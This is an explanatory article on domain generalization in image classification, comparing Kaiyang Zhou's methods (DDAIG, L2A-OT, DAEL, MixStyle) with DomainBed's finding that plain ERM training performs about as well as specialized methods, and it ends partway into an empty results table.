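# Kaiyang Zhou's domain generalization methods and DomainBed's finding on plain training

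## What did DomainBed test, and what did it find about plain training?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from one or more sources so that it works on data from a source it has never seen. A "domain" here is a source of data with its own distribution. PACS, a standard benchmark of 9,991 images, has four of them: photos, art, cartoons and sketches, all covering the same seven classes. A researcher might train a classifier on the photos, art and cartoons and then test it on the sketches. The model gets no sketches at all during training, not even unlabeled ones. (If it did get unlabeled ones, the problem would be domain adaptation, which is easier.)

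Each source domain *d* supplies labeled examples (*x*, *y*) from its own distribution P(X^d, Y^d), and the goal is to learn a predictor *f* with low error on a new domain whose distribution is unknown. No method is guaranteed to work on an arbitrary new distribution, so every method has to assume that something stays constant across domains. The simplest approach is ordinary supervised training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM) in this literature. It pools all *n* source examples, ignores their domains, and looks for the *f* that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures the error on one example. ERM is the baseline that specialized methods try to beat.

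Researchers usually score a method with leave-one-domain-out testing. On PACS, they train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeat this until each domain has been the test domain once, and average the four accuracies.

Kaiyang Zhou is the lead author of four methods meant to improve on ERM (DDAIG, L2A-OT, DAEL and MixStyle) and of a widely used survey of the field in the journal IEEE TPAMI. He is an assistant professor of computer science at Hong Kong Baptist University, according to his homepage.

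By 2020, new methods were appearing every year, each with its own mix of datasets, network sizes and tuning habits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz responded in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) with DomainBed, a testbed that runs many methods on the same datasets with the same tuning budget. Much of their paper is about how to choose the final model to test, which earlier work had often skipped.

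### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Model selection means choosing among hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight on any extra loss term, as well as among training checkpoints and variants of the architecture. This is easy in ordinary supervised learning because researchers can hold back data that resemble the test data and keep the model that scores best on them. In domain generalization, no held-back data resemble the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that some earlier papers used heuristics whose behavior nobody had studied, while others did not say how they chose their hyperparameters and so may have tuned them on the test domain. A gain credited to a new algorithm may also come from more thorough tuning.

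DomainBed implements three selection criteria. Suppose again that sketches are the test domain in PACS, and that each domain has a random 80/20 split.

In training-domain validation, researchers train models on the large splits of photos, art and cartoons, pool the three small splits, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on that pool. This assumes that test data will resemble training data. The method has some theoretical support, since a known bound limits the error on a test domain to the error on the training domain plus a measure of how far the two distributions diverge. That divergence may be large between sketches and photos.

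With three source domains, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains three models with the same hyperparameters, each on two of the domains, and scores each model on the domain left out of its training. It then trains a final model on all three, using the hyperparameters with the best average score. This method assumes that the source and test domains are all drawn from one "meta-distribution" over domains, so that performance on unseen cartoons predicts performance on unseen sketches.

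Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain, in this case sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this valid benchmarking, because domain generalization does not allow access to the test domain when choosing a model. They still report oracle results, but they evaluate each algorithm on the test domain only 20 times, once per hyperparameter setting, and only at the last checkpoint, so training cannot be stopped when test-domain accuracy peaks. Because of that limit, oracle scores can be too high or too low.

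Leave-one-domain-out testing is easy to confuse with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Every DomainBed result comes from testing the final model on a domain held out of training, whichever selection criterion is used. Cross-validation is one of those criteria, and it uses only the source domains, never the test domain. If a paper reports "leave-one-domain-out" results, readers therefore know how the models were tested, but not necessarily how the hyperparameters were chosen.

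Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a domain generalization algorithm also specify how to select its model. Any selection rule relies on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the source domains, and finding good assumptions of this kind is central to the research problem. They regard an algorithm without such a rule as incomplete, though possibly useful as a stepping-stone. They also ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to state how they limited access to the test domain.

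### The July 2020 experiments

The first version of DomainBed covers ERM and eight other methods. Four of them (CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN) push the network toward features that have the same distribution in every source domain. CORAL, for instance, matches the features' means and covariances across domains. IRM looks for features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every domain. Group DRO puts more weight on domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images and labels from pairs of domains, and MLDG uses meta-learning to train the network to generalize from some source domains to others.

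DomainBed includes seven datasets. Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST are synthetic variants of the MNIST handwritten digits. The others are PACS, Office-Home (65 classes in four styles, from clipart to real photos), VLCS (photos from four older collections), Terra Incognita (wild animals caught by camera traps at four locations) and DomainNet, by far the largest, with 586,575 images in six domains.

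For each algorithm and each test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and used each criterion to choose among them. They repeated the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search, which papers in this field often leave out. In total they trained 45,900 networks. Outside the two digit datasets, every run used standard data augmentation (random crops, flips, color changes and occasional conversion to gray) and started from a ResNet-50, a fairly large image network already trained on the labeled ImageNet collection. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, later criticized this starting point because ImageNet may resemble the test domains.

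With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best other method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, a lead no bigger than the noise, and the weakest, Group DRO, averaged 65.5%. With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, ERM averaged 63.8% and the top method, MMD, averaged 64.7%. With oracle selection, ERM averaged 68.9% and MMD was again highest at 69.4%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection criterion. ERM's accuracies in this version were as follows:

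| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

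Colored MNIST accounts for most of the 3.2 points that ERM loses on average under cross-validation. ERM drops 17.8 points on that dataset, which adds about 2.5 points to the average loss across all seven. The average loss over the other six is only 0.8 points, and PACS is the only natural dataset with a sizable loss.

The collapse probably comes from how Colored MNIST is built. The task has two classes. The shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its color agrees strongly with the label in two of the three domains and is reversed in the third. When the test domain is one of the two where color agrees, the sources are one domain where color helps and one where it misleads. Cross-validation trains on one of these and scores on the other, so a network that has learned the color rule scores far below 50%, and one that has learned almost nothing is selected because it scores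 about 50%. The per-domain results fit this account. ERM's accuracy on the two agreeing domains falls from about 73% to about 46%, and on the reversed domain it is 10% under both criteria. The gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence about which criterion suits photos and sketches.

Colored MNIST is also the clearest case where whether a method seems to work depends on the selection rule. On the reversed domain, IRM scores 10.1% with training-domain validation and 65.2% with oracle selection, while ERM scores 10.0% and 30.0%. The random search could evidently produce IRM networks that resist the misleading color, but selecting networks by their accuracy on the source domains could not find them.

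### Why plain training did so well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made two comparisons. The one above covers nine algorithms under equal conditions. In the other, they compared their ERM with the best accuracies that other researchers had published. ERM did better on all four benchmarks they listed, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. But the conditions in this comparison were not equal, because most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18 or features taken from it.

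Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four reasons why plain training (ERM) compared so well with published results: a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful hyperparameter tuning and the use of all the digits in Rotated MNIST, where earlier work had built every domain from the same 1,000. None of these was new, but they thought they might be the first to combine all four. They added that the result "does not refute prior work", since some competing methods might overtake ERM given the same treatment.

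The ICLR version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested two of the four suspected causes, network size and augmentation. Averaged over all seven datasets, moving ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 added 3.7 points, and augmentation added only 0.5. The two digit datasets use neither a ResNet nor augmentation, so they lower both averages. Over the other five, the larger network added about 5 points and augmentation about 0.7. On PACS and Office-Home, with augmentation on, the larger network added more than six points. Augmentation helped a good deal on Terra Incognita and slightly hurt on Office-Home. Its small average may understate its value, because the networks had already been pretrained on ImageNet with augmentation. Still, network size looks like the main reason DomainBed's ERM beat older published numbers, and comparing a ResNet-18 method with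 a ResNet-50 baseline gives little information about the method.

### What the ICLR 2021 version changed

The later version has fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models. The five additions are MTL, ARM, VREx, SagNet and RSC. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also reran the earlier algorithms, so the numbers differ from those of July 2020 even for the same method, and the two sets should not be mixed. ERM now averages 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 68.7% with oracle selection. CORAL has the best average under all three, with 67.5%, 65.0% and 69.2%.

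The paper's best-known claim, that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any selection criterion, holds for training-domain validation and the oracle but not for leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, where CORAL leads by 1.8 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, but with three repetitions per result, only a large and steady difference would have been. The claim also concerns averages over seven datasets, and the gap can be larger on a single dataset. On Office-Home, with training-domain validation, CORAL scored 68.7% and ERM 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3. The results seem to support the conclusion that no algorithm clearly beats ERM across the board, but not that none ever beats it.

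The claim about published results also became more modest. It had been that ERM beat every earlier result, but RSC, a method that trains a network while repeatedly discarding its most active features, had since reported 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's new 85.5%. The revised claim was that ERM beat the best earlier results on average, by 81.9% to 81.6% over four benchmarks. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC inside DomainBed, under the same conditions as ERM, it reached only 85.2% on PACS and lost its lead. Differences in tuning, selection or implementation could each explain the 2.6-point drop from RSC's published figure.

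The DomainBed researchers cautioned that a claim that an algorithm does not outperform ERM holds only for a specific setting, and they left readers to judge whether theirs was the relevant one. They also pointed out that many of the competing algorithms can behave like ERM, because the random search may set their extra loss term close to zero. This helps explain why so many of the scores are so close. They recommended using ERM or CORAL in practice.

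Plain training could do better than DomainBed's ERM. In *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues (2023) kept the basic approach but made better use of the training data, chose model parameters more carefully and regularized the network's weights. They report an improvement of more than 5% over standard ERM across five datasets.

### Zhou's methods in DomainBed

The July 2020 experiments did not re-run any of Zhou's four methods. The paper includes only one of them, DDAIG, and reports accuracies copied from Zhou's own publication. DDAIG is therefore part of the unequal comparison with the literature, and the finding that rivals barely beat ERM under identical conditions does not cover it.

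The ICLR version didn't add DDAIG, L2A-OT, DAEL or MixStyle either. MixStyle could hardly have been included, since *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021) came out at the same conference. After the code repository's last update in July 2024, its front page, Facebook Research's *Welcome to DomainBed* (2020), listed 32 entries under available algorithms, including ERM++ but still none of these four. The page invites anyone to submit an algorithm, and MixStyle's code is public, so the most likely explanation is that nobody contributed them.

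## How do Zhou's image-synthesis and ensemble methods compare with strong plain training?

In 2020 Zhou and his coauthors introduced DDAIG, L2A-OT and DAEL. DDAIG and L2A-OT add synthetic images from invented domains to the training data. DAEL trains a separate classifier for each source domain and averages their predictions. With a ResNet-18, all three beat the team's plain-training baseline (labeled "vanilla" in the papers) by 3 to 4 points on PACS and by about 1 point on Office-Home. DomainBed's version of plain training, ERM, beats the same baseline by more, but it uses a larger network.

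### Training on images from invented domains

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Domain-Adversarial Image Generation for Domain Generalisation*, built DDAIG from three networks. A label classifier *f* predicts the class of an image, a domain classifier *h* predicts its source domain, and a generator *T* outputs a pattern of changes the same size as the image. Adding a scaled copy of the pattern to the original gives the synthetic image:

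x̃ = x + λT(x)

The weight λ, typically between 0.1 and 0.7, sets how visible the change is. If *y* is the true class, *d* the true domain, and J_L and J_D the cross-entropy losses for class and domain, each training step makes three updates:

1. The generator moves to lower J_L(f(x̃), y) − J_D(h(x̃), d). The first term is low when the label classifier still recognizes the class. Because of the minus sign, the second term rewards images whose source domain the domain classifier gets wrong.
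2. The label classifier moves to lower ½J_L(f(x), y) + ½J_L(f(x̃), y), so real and synthetic images count equally.
3. The domain classifier moves to lower J_D(h(x), d), using real images only.

On PACS, the label classifier trains only on real images for the first three epochs, until the generator's output is more reliable. At test time, only the label classifier remains.

The domain loss doesn't guarantee new domains, because the generator could raise it just by making photos look like cartoons, which are already in the training data. Zhou and colleagues argue that this won't happen, because pushing an image away from one of three source domains raises the scores of the other two equally. But that holds only if the domain classifier rates the other two as equally likely. The gradient on each score equals the probability that the classifier currently gives that domain, so an image that looks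 slightly more like a cartoon than a painting gets a stronger push toward cartoons. The problem may be small in practice, since the synthetic images lie apart from the source domains in a plot of image features on PACS.

L2A-OT rewards distance from the source domains more directly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, trained a generator *G* that takes a batch of images X_k from source domain *k*, plus the label k̃ of an invented domain, and outputs a transformed batch. By default there are as many invented domains as source domains. The generator's loss has four parts:

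- **Novelty:** d(G(X_k, k̃), X_k), the distance between the transformed images and the originals, which training maximizes.
- **Diversity:** the distance *d* between the images of different invented domains, which training also maximizes.
- **Cycle consistency:** ‖G(G(X_k, k̃), k) − X_k‖₁, the pixel error after *G* translates an image back to its original domain. Minimizing it preserves the structure of the image.
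- **Classification:** the cross-entropy between the true class and a pretrained classifier's prediction for the transformed image. Minimizing it preserves the class.

The full loss is −λ_Domain(L_Novel + L_Diversity) + λ_Cycle L_Cycle + λ_CE L_CE. As in DDAIG, the final classifier learns equally from real and synthetic images.

The distance *d* comes from optimal transport, which measures the lowest total cost of rearranging one distribution into another. Here the cost of matching two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their features, taken from a fixed network trained to tell domains apart. "Far" therefore means far in the features that distinguish domains. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so L2A-OT uses a standard approximation, the Sinkhorn distance *W*. Since two batches from the same domain are also some distance apart, the final measure subtracts that background:

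d(P_a, P_b) = 2E[W(X_a, X_b)] − E[W(X_a, X_a′)] − E[W(X_b, X_b′)]

where X_a and X_a′ are separate batches from the same distribution, and likewise X_b and X_b′.

The ablations suggest that new styles help when the synthetic images keep their class and supplement the real data. On Digits-DG, a benchmark made from four digit collections, the vanilla model averages 73.7% accuracy. It reaches 73.8% with added images that StarGAN, an existing translation network, converted from one source domain to another, and 78.1% with L2A-OT. Without its cycle-consistency and classification losses, L2A-OT falls to 73.9%. DDAIG reaches 77.6% with real and synthetic images together but only 72.9% with synthetic images alone. However, the digit classifier is a small network trained from scratch, so these ablations provide little evidence of how much a large pretrained network would gain.

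The DDAIG paper gives a range for λ but no rule for selecting it. On Digits-DG, DDAIG beat plain training at all four tested values of λ (0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), with averages from 76.6% to 76.8%. The reported average is higher, at 77.6%, because it combines the best score that any λ achieved on each of the four test domains, and each of these scores comes from a different λ. Oracle selection, which picks λ by test-domain accuracy, would produce this pattern, although validation on the source domains could have picked the same values. With any single tested λ, the gain over plain training would be at most about 3.1 points rather than 3.9. The paper doesn't report results for each λ on PACS or Office-Home. A similar effect would matter most on Office-Home, where DDAIG's gain is 0.8 points.

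L2A-OT's selection rule is clearer. Zhou and colleagues chose its loss weights from six combinations according to performance on source validation data.

### Training an expert for each source domain

Many methods look for features that are the same in every domain. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Domain Adaptive Ensemble Learning* that this can discard useful information, such as texture, which may differ among the source domains and still help on the target. Their method, DAEL, has one shared feature extractor and K classifier heads, one per source domain. Each head Eᵢ is the "expert" on domain *i*.

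Training uses two versions of each image *x*. The weakly augmented version a(x) has simple flips and shifts, while the strongly augmented version A(x) has heavier distortions such as rotation and shearing. The first loss term teaches each expert its own domain, with H as the cross-entropy:

L_ce = (1/K) Σᵢ E[H(y, Eᵢ(a(xⁱ)))]

The second term trains the other experts to handle that domain together:

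L_cr = (1/K) Σᵢ E[‖Eᵢ(a(xⁱ)) − (1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} Eⱼ(A(xⁱ))‖²]

Suppose sketches are the test domain in PACS and the current image is a cartoon. The cartoon expert receives a weakly augmented version of the image and outputs class probabilities, which serve as a fixed target. The photo and art experts receive a strongly augmented version, and training pulls the average of their outputs toward that target. This imitates testing on sketches, when the model has no sketch expert and averages the outputs of all three experts.

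For domain generalization, DAEL's total loss is L_ce + L_cr, with no weight to tune. DAEL also has a domain adaptation version, which adds a third term for unlabeled images from the target domain.

Because L_cr compares the target with an average, the gradient for each head depends on the group's error, not the head's own. Heads can therefore disagree as long as their average is right. On miniDomainNet, a reduced version of DomainNet, training the average gave 61.73%, against 60.20% for training each head separately and 60.09% for a single classifier. These were domain adaptation experiments, though, in which the model also saw unlabeled target images.

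### The gap to DomainBed's ERM

In their main table, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed DDAIG's 65.5% as the best earlier result on Office-Home, where their plain training (ERM) reached 67.5%. Their appendix lists DDAIG at 83.1% on PACS, where their ERM reached 85.7%. DDAIG's original experiments used a ResNet-18 and only random crops and flips. The tables below compare these results with those of the other two methods.

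| PACS | Network | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's vanilla | ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 96.0 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| DDAIG | ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 83.1 |
| L2A-OT | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 73.6 | 82.8 |
| DAEL | ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| DomainBed's ERM (July 2020) | ResNet-50 | 88.1 | 78.0 | 97.8 | 79.1 | 85.7 |

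| Office-Home | Network | Art | Clipart | Product | Real World | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's vanilla | ResNet-18 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 64.7 |
| DDAIG | ResNet-18 | 59.2 | 52.3 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 65.5 |
| L2A-OT | ResNet-18 | 60.6 | 50.1 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 65.6 |
| DAEL | ResNet-18 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 66.1 |
| DomainBed's ERM (July 2020) | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 67.5 |

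DDAIG adds 3.6 points to the vanilla average on PACS and 0.8 on Office-Home. DomainBed's ERM scores 6.2 points above the same baseline on PACS and 2.8 above it on Office-Home. Someone starting from Zhou's vanilla model in 2020 would have gained more by adopting DomainBed's training recipe than by adding DDAIG.

This doesn't show that DDAIG fails on a larger network, because no published result combines DDAIG with DomainBed's training recipe. If the gains from DDAIG and the recipe added up, the combination would reach 89.3% on PACS and 68.3% on Office-Home. If the larger network already provided everything that DDAIG provides, accuracy would stay at 85.7% and 67.5%. DDAIG could also lower accuracy.

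Results for other methods give some reason to doubt that the gains would fully add up. Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained ERM with a stronger network, Inception-ResNet, and found that none of the specialized methods they added to it helped. Their main comparison includes ten such methods but none of Zhou's. In *ERM++*, an improved form of plain training reaches 89.8% on PACS and 74.7% on Office-Home with a ResNet-50. Combining it with MIRO, a domain generalization method, raises Office-Home to 76.3% but lowers PACS to 88.8%.

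Zhou's gains on PACS don't seem to come from an unusually weak baseline. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports 79.8% on PACS for ERM with a ResNet-18, DomainBed's default settings and training-domain validation. Zhou's baseline is almost the same, at 79.5%.

DDAIG beats that 79.8% by 3.3 points, L2A-OT by 3.0 and DAEL by 3.6. This is probably the best evidence for the three methods because the network is the same size, although the numbers come from separate experiments. But the advantage is uneven. On sketches, ERM with DomainBed's settings scores 73.6%, which is 4.4 points above Zhou's vanilla model, equal to L2A-OT and only 1.1 points below DDAIG.

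DomainBed's stronger augmentation may explain much of that difference on sketches. When Sivaprasad and colleagues added DomainBed's augmentation to a ResNet-18, sketch accuracy rose from 74.4% to 80.3%, while the average over all four domains rose by only 0.7 points. They used oracle selection and got much lower photo scores than other papers, so their results are useful here only when compared with each other. DomainBed also converts some training images to gray, which makes them more like sketches. *Variational Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (2021) omits this step on the grounds that it may introduce "prior knowledge of the target domain". Either way, a fair test has to give both sides the same augmentation.

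A smaller problem is that the three papers report identical vanilla scores in all eight domains, even though their learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths differ. Zhou and his coauthors evidently reused one set of baseline results, so the gains of L2A-OT and DAEL may partly reflect a different training schedule. The effect is probably small, because *Learning to Augment via Implicit Differentiation for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reported new per-domain ERM scores with yet another schedule, and the averages were again 79.5% on PACS and 64.5% on Office-Home.

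### What lies behind DAEL's gain

DAEL has the highest averages of the three, but its gains vary widely between domains. On PACS it beats vanilla by 7.6 points on art and 9.7 on sketches, but falls below it by 1.5 points on cartoons and 0.4 on photos. On Office-Home, essentially all of its 1.4-point average gain comes from Clipart, which improves by 5.7 points. The other three domains change by half a point or less, and two of them get worse. DDAIG's Office-Home gain also comes mostly from Clipart (2.9 points), whereas L2A-OT improves every domain by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

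An average can also understate the benefit of a method that helps where the domain gap is widest. DAEL scores 55.1% on Clipart, higher than the 53.4% for DomainBed's ERM, even though DAEL uses a smaller network. On sketches, the two score almost the same.

It is less clear which part of DAEL produces the gain. DAEL trains on strongly augmented images, unlike the vanilla model, so Zhou and colleagues also tested plain training with strong augmentation. On miniDomainNet, this raised plain training's accuracy only from 54.76% to 55.12%, while DAEL reached 61.73%, and they concluded that collaborative training of the experts was the key. But only DAEL had unlabeled target images in this experiment. Another of their ablations gives 56.35%, apparently for DAEL without the target-data loss. If so, DAEL's lead over strongly augmented plain training shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.2 under domain generalization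 conditions.

In that control, strong augmentation raised plain training's score by 3.9 points on sketches and lowered it by 2.7 on real images. DAEL shows a similar pattern on PACS and Office-Home, where its gains come mostly from art, sketches and clipart, with small losses on photographic domains. Augmentation could therefore explain a good part of DAEL's gains. The kind of augmentation matters, since *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* reports that the general-purpose techniques Mixup, CutMix and Cutout all lowered the vanilla baseline's average on PACS.

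Averaging several predictions may also help. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) reports that an ensemble of plain ERM models scored 87.6% on PACS and 70.8% on Office-Home under DomainBed's protocol, compared with 84.4% and 66.6% for a single ERM model. DAEL's heads share one feature extractor, so they are probably less varied than separate networks and would gain less from averaging.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train four models on PACS and Office-Home without any target images:

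1. ERM with weak augmentation.
2. ERM with DAEL's strong augmentation.
3. A shared network with one head per domain, trained with L_ce alone on both weakly and strongly augmented images, with the heads averaged at test time.
4. Full DAEL.

The difference between models 1 and 2 would measure the effect of augmentation, and the difference between models 3 and 4 would measure what the collaborative loss adds. All four should have the same training schedule, tuning budget and selection rule, and each should be tested with both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. DAEL processes each image twice per step, so the ERM runs should get equal computation. For DDAIG and L2A-OT, a simpler control would be to train DomainBed's ERM with and without the generated images, again on both networks.

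Nobody seems to have published a re-run of DDAIG, L2A-OT or DAEL under DomainBed's protocol, although such experiments are feasible. *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) compares 22 methods in DomainBed with a ResNet-18, using 60 trials for each unseen domain. Wang and colleagues include DDAIG and L2A-OT in their 2022 comparison, but the figures for both appear to come from the original papers.

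## Does MixStyle's gain hold up under DomainBed's conditions?

Other researchers have tested MixStyle under DomainBed's conditions at least twice. Both times it beat plain training (ERM) on PACS, by 2.8 points with a ResNet-18 and by 1.0 with a ResNet-50. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.3 points higher than ERM with the ResNet-18 but 3.9 points lower with the ResNet-50.

### How MixStyle changes an image's style

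An image network turns a picture into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a channel over all positions reflect how much of the pattern the image contains and how unevenly it is spread, but not where it is. In early layers the patterns are simple, such as edges and patches of color, so μ and σ mostly describe color, texture and contrast.

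Research on style transfer had already used this. In 2017 Huang and Belongie introduced adaptive instance normalization, which replaces the channel means and standard deviations of one image with those of another. The first image takes on the second one's style, while its content stays recognizable. In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou and his coauthors plotted the same statistics for a ResNet-18 trained on all four PACS domains. The statistics clustered by domain in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, called residual blocks, and by class in the fourth.

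MixStyle blends these statistics between training images. For an image with features *x* and a partner from the same batch with features x̃, it computes for each channel:

γ_mix = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

β_mix = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

MixStyle(x) = γ_mix · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β_mix

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 4 in the original image, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1 in the partner image. With λ = 0.9, the new mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 and the new standard deviation is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. An activation of 10, which was two standard deviations above the old mean, moves to two above the new one, at 2.4 + 2 × 3.7 = 9.8. The strongest position in the channel is still the strongest, so MixStyle preserves the layout of the image.

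MixStyle draws the weight λ separately for each image from a Beta(α, α) distribution, with α = 0.1 by default. About four-fifths of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most images either keep nearly all of their own style or take nearly all of their partner's. MixStyle is active in a random half of training steps and never at test time. It treats the means and deviations as constants when computing gradients, so that training does not undo the change. Partners can come from a random shuffle of the batch or, if domain labels are available, from a different domain.

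All this takes a few lines of code and adds no parameters, whereas L2A-OT has to train a separate image generator.

### The gains in Zhou's own tests

The original experiments used a ResNet-18 on PACS and Office-Home and a small network on Digits-DG. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, a longer version of the conference paper, added the Office-Home result for partners from another domain. Average accuracies on the unseen domains were:

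| Benchmark | Vanilla | MixStyle, random partners | MixStyle, partners from another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Digits-DG | 73.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Office-Home | 64.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 |

On PACS, nearly all of the gain comes from the domains where vanilla training does worst or where style differs most. When MixStyle mixes styles from different domains, accuracy rises by 7.1 points on art and 6.7 on sketches, and stays at about 96% on photos. Mixing only within a domain gives 80.4%, so most of the benefit depends on mixing across domains. MixStyle's best PACS average is 0.9 points above L2A-OT's, but L2A-OT is 1.6 points ahead on Digits-DG and about level on Office-Home.

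The Office-Home gain is small and comes entirely from Clipart, where accuracy rises from 49.4% to 53.4% with random partners. The other three domains each lose 0.1 to 0.3 points. When partners must come from another domain, those losses grow to between 0.8 and 1.6 points and almost cancel the gain on Clipart.

The MixStyle conference paper came out in 2021, after the first version of DomainBed, but does not cite it. It compares MixStyle with Zhou's vanilla baseline, general-purpose techniques such as Mixup, and published results of other methods.

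### How were the settings chosen?

Neither MixStyle paper states a rule for choosing settings. Both compare placements of MixStyle in the network by performance on unseen domains. The table gives PACS accuracy with random partners and, for person re-identification, the score of a network trained on one collection of street-camera images and tested on another.

| Blocks followed by MixStyle | PACS accuracy | Re-identification score |
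|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| All four | 75.6 | 10.2 |

The main results use blocks 1 to 3 for PACS and blocks 1 and 2 for re-identification, in each case the placement that scored best on unseen data. The default α = 0.1 also did best on PACS, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.7% as α rose to 0.4. If Zhou and his coauthors chose the settings from these comparisons, that was oracle selection. But they may have fixed the settings first and run the comparisons afterwards.

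Oracle selection probably wouldn't explain all of MixStyle's 3.3-point gain on PACS. The gain would still be 2.1 points with MixStyle after blocks 1 and 2, and 2.2 points with α = 0.4. Placement matters, though, because the gain would be only 0.6 points with MixStyle after the first block alone.

There is a good reason to avoid the fourth block, even without test data. After that block, a ResNet averages each channel over all positions and passes only the averages to the classifier. The standardized activations in the MixStyle formula average to zero, so the classifier would receive exactly β_mix. When λ is close to 0, β_mix comes almost entirely from the partner image, but training still uses the original image's label. With the default settings, this would affect about a fifth of training images, although some partners would belong to the same class as the original.

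Choosing among the other placements is harder. Training-domain validation, which scores models on held-out images from the source domains, gives little basis for choosing on PACS. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* reports average accuracies on held-out source images of 99.50% for vanilla training and 99.56% for MixStyle. If a fifth of the source images were held out, as in DomainBed, that difference would be about one image. On the unseen domains, the two methods differ by 3 to 4 points.

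MixStyle's source accuracy was slightly higher for all four choices of test domain, so the tiny difference may be real. But a researcher comparing single runs with different placements or values of α would mostly be choosing based on noise. Selecting on source accuracy can even favor the worse model. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on PACS with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Compared with ERM, source accuracy rose by 1.0 point, while accuracy on the unseen domains fell by 1.5 points.

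Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation should do better here because it scores every setting on source domains held out of training, though it would require three extra training runs per setting on PACS. The alternative is to use the published defaults without a search, but any oracle selection behind those defaults then affects every later test on PACS.

### Re-runs by other researchers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, re-ran MixStyle, ERM and about twenty other methods in DomainBed with a ResNet-18. They ran 60 trials for each unseen domain and drew settings such as the learning rate and batch size according to DomainBed's rules. Their main text describes an 80/20 split of the data but doesn't say how they selected the final models. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, reprinted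 most of these figures and labeled them leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. The early-branching paper cited in the previous section gives the same 79.8% for ERM on PACS but labels it training-domain validation.

Cha and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. They cut DomainBed's search from roughly 4,142 to 396 training runs per method and tripled the number of training steps on DomainNet. They searched for MixStyle's own settings only on PACS, starting from the published values, and reused the result on the other four datasets. They placed MixStyle after blocks 1 to 3, with α = 0.1 and domain labels.

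In *Mixstyle-Entropy*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) independently re-tested MixStyle on VLCS with both networks. They used Zhou's own software toolbox with fixed training settings, not DomainBed, and they don't specify the selection rule.

Each cell below gives ERM's accuracy, then MixStyle's, then the difference.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Cha and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Tang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Tang and colleagues, ResNet-50 |
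|---|---|---|---|---|
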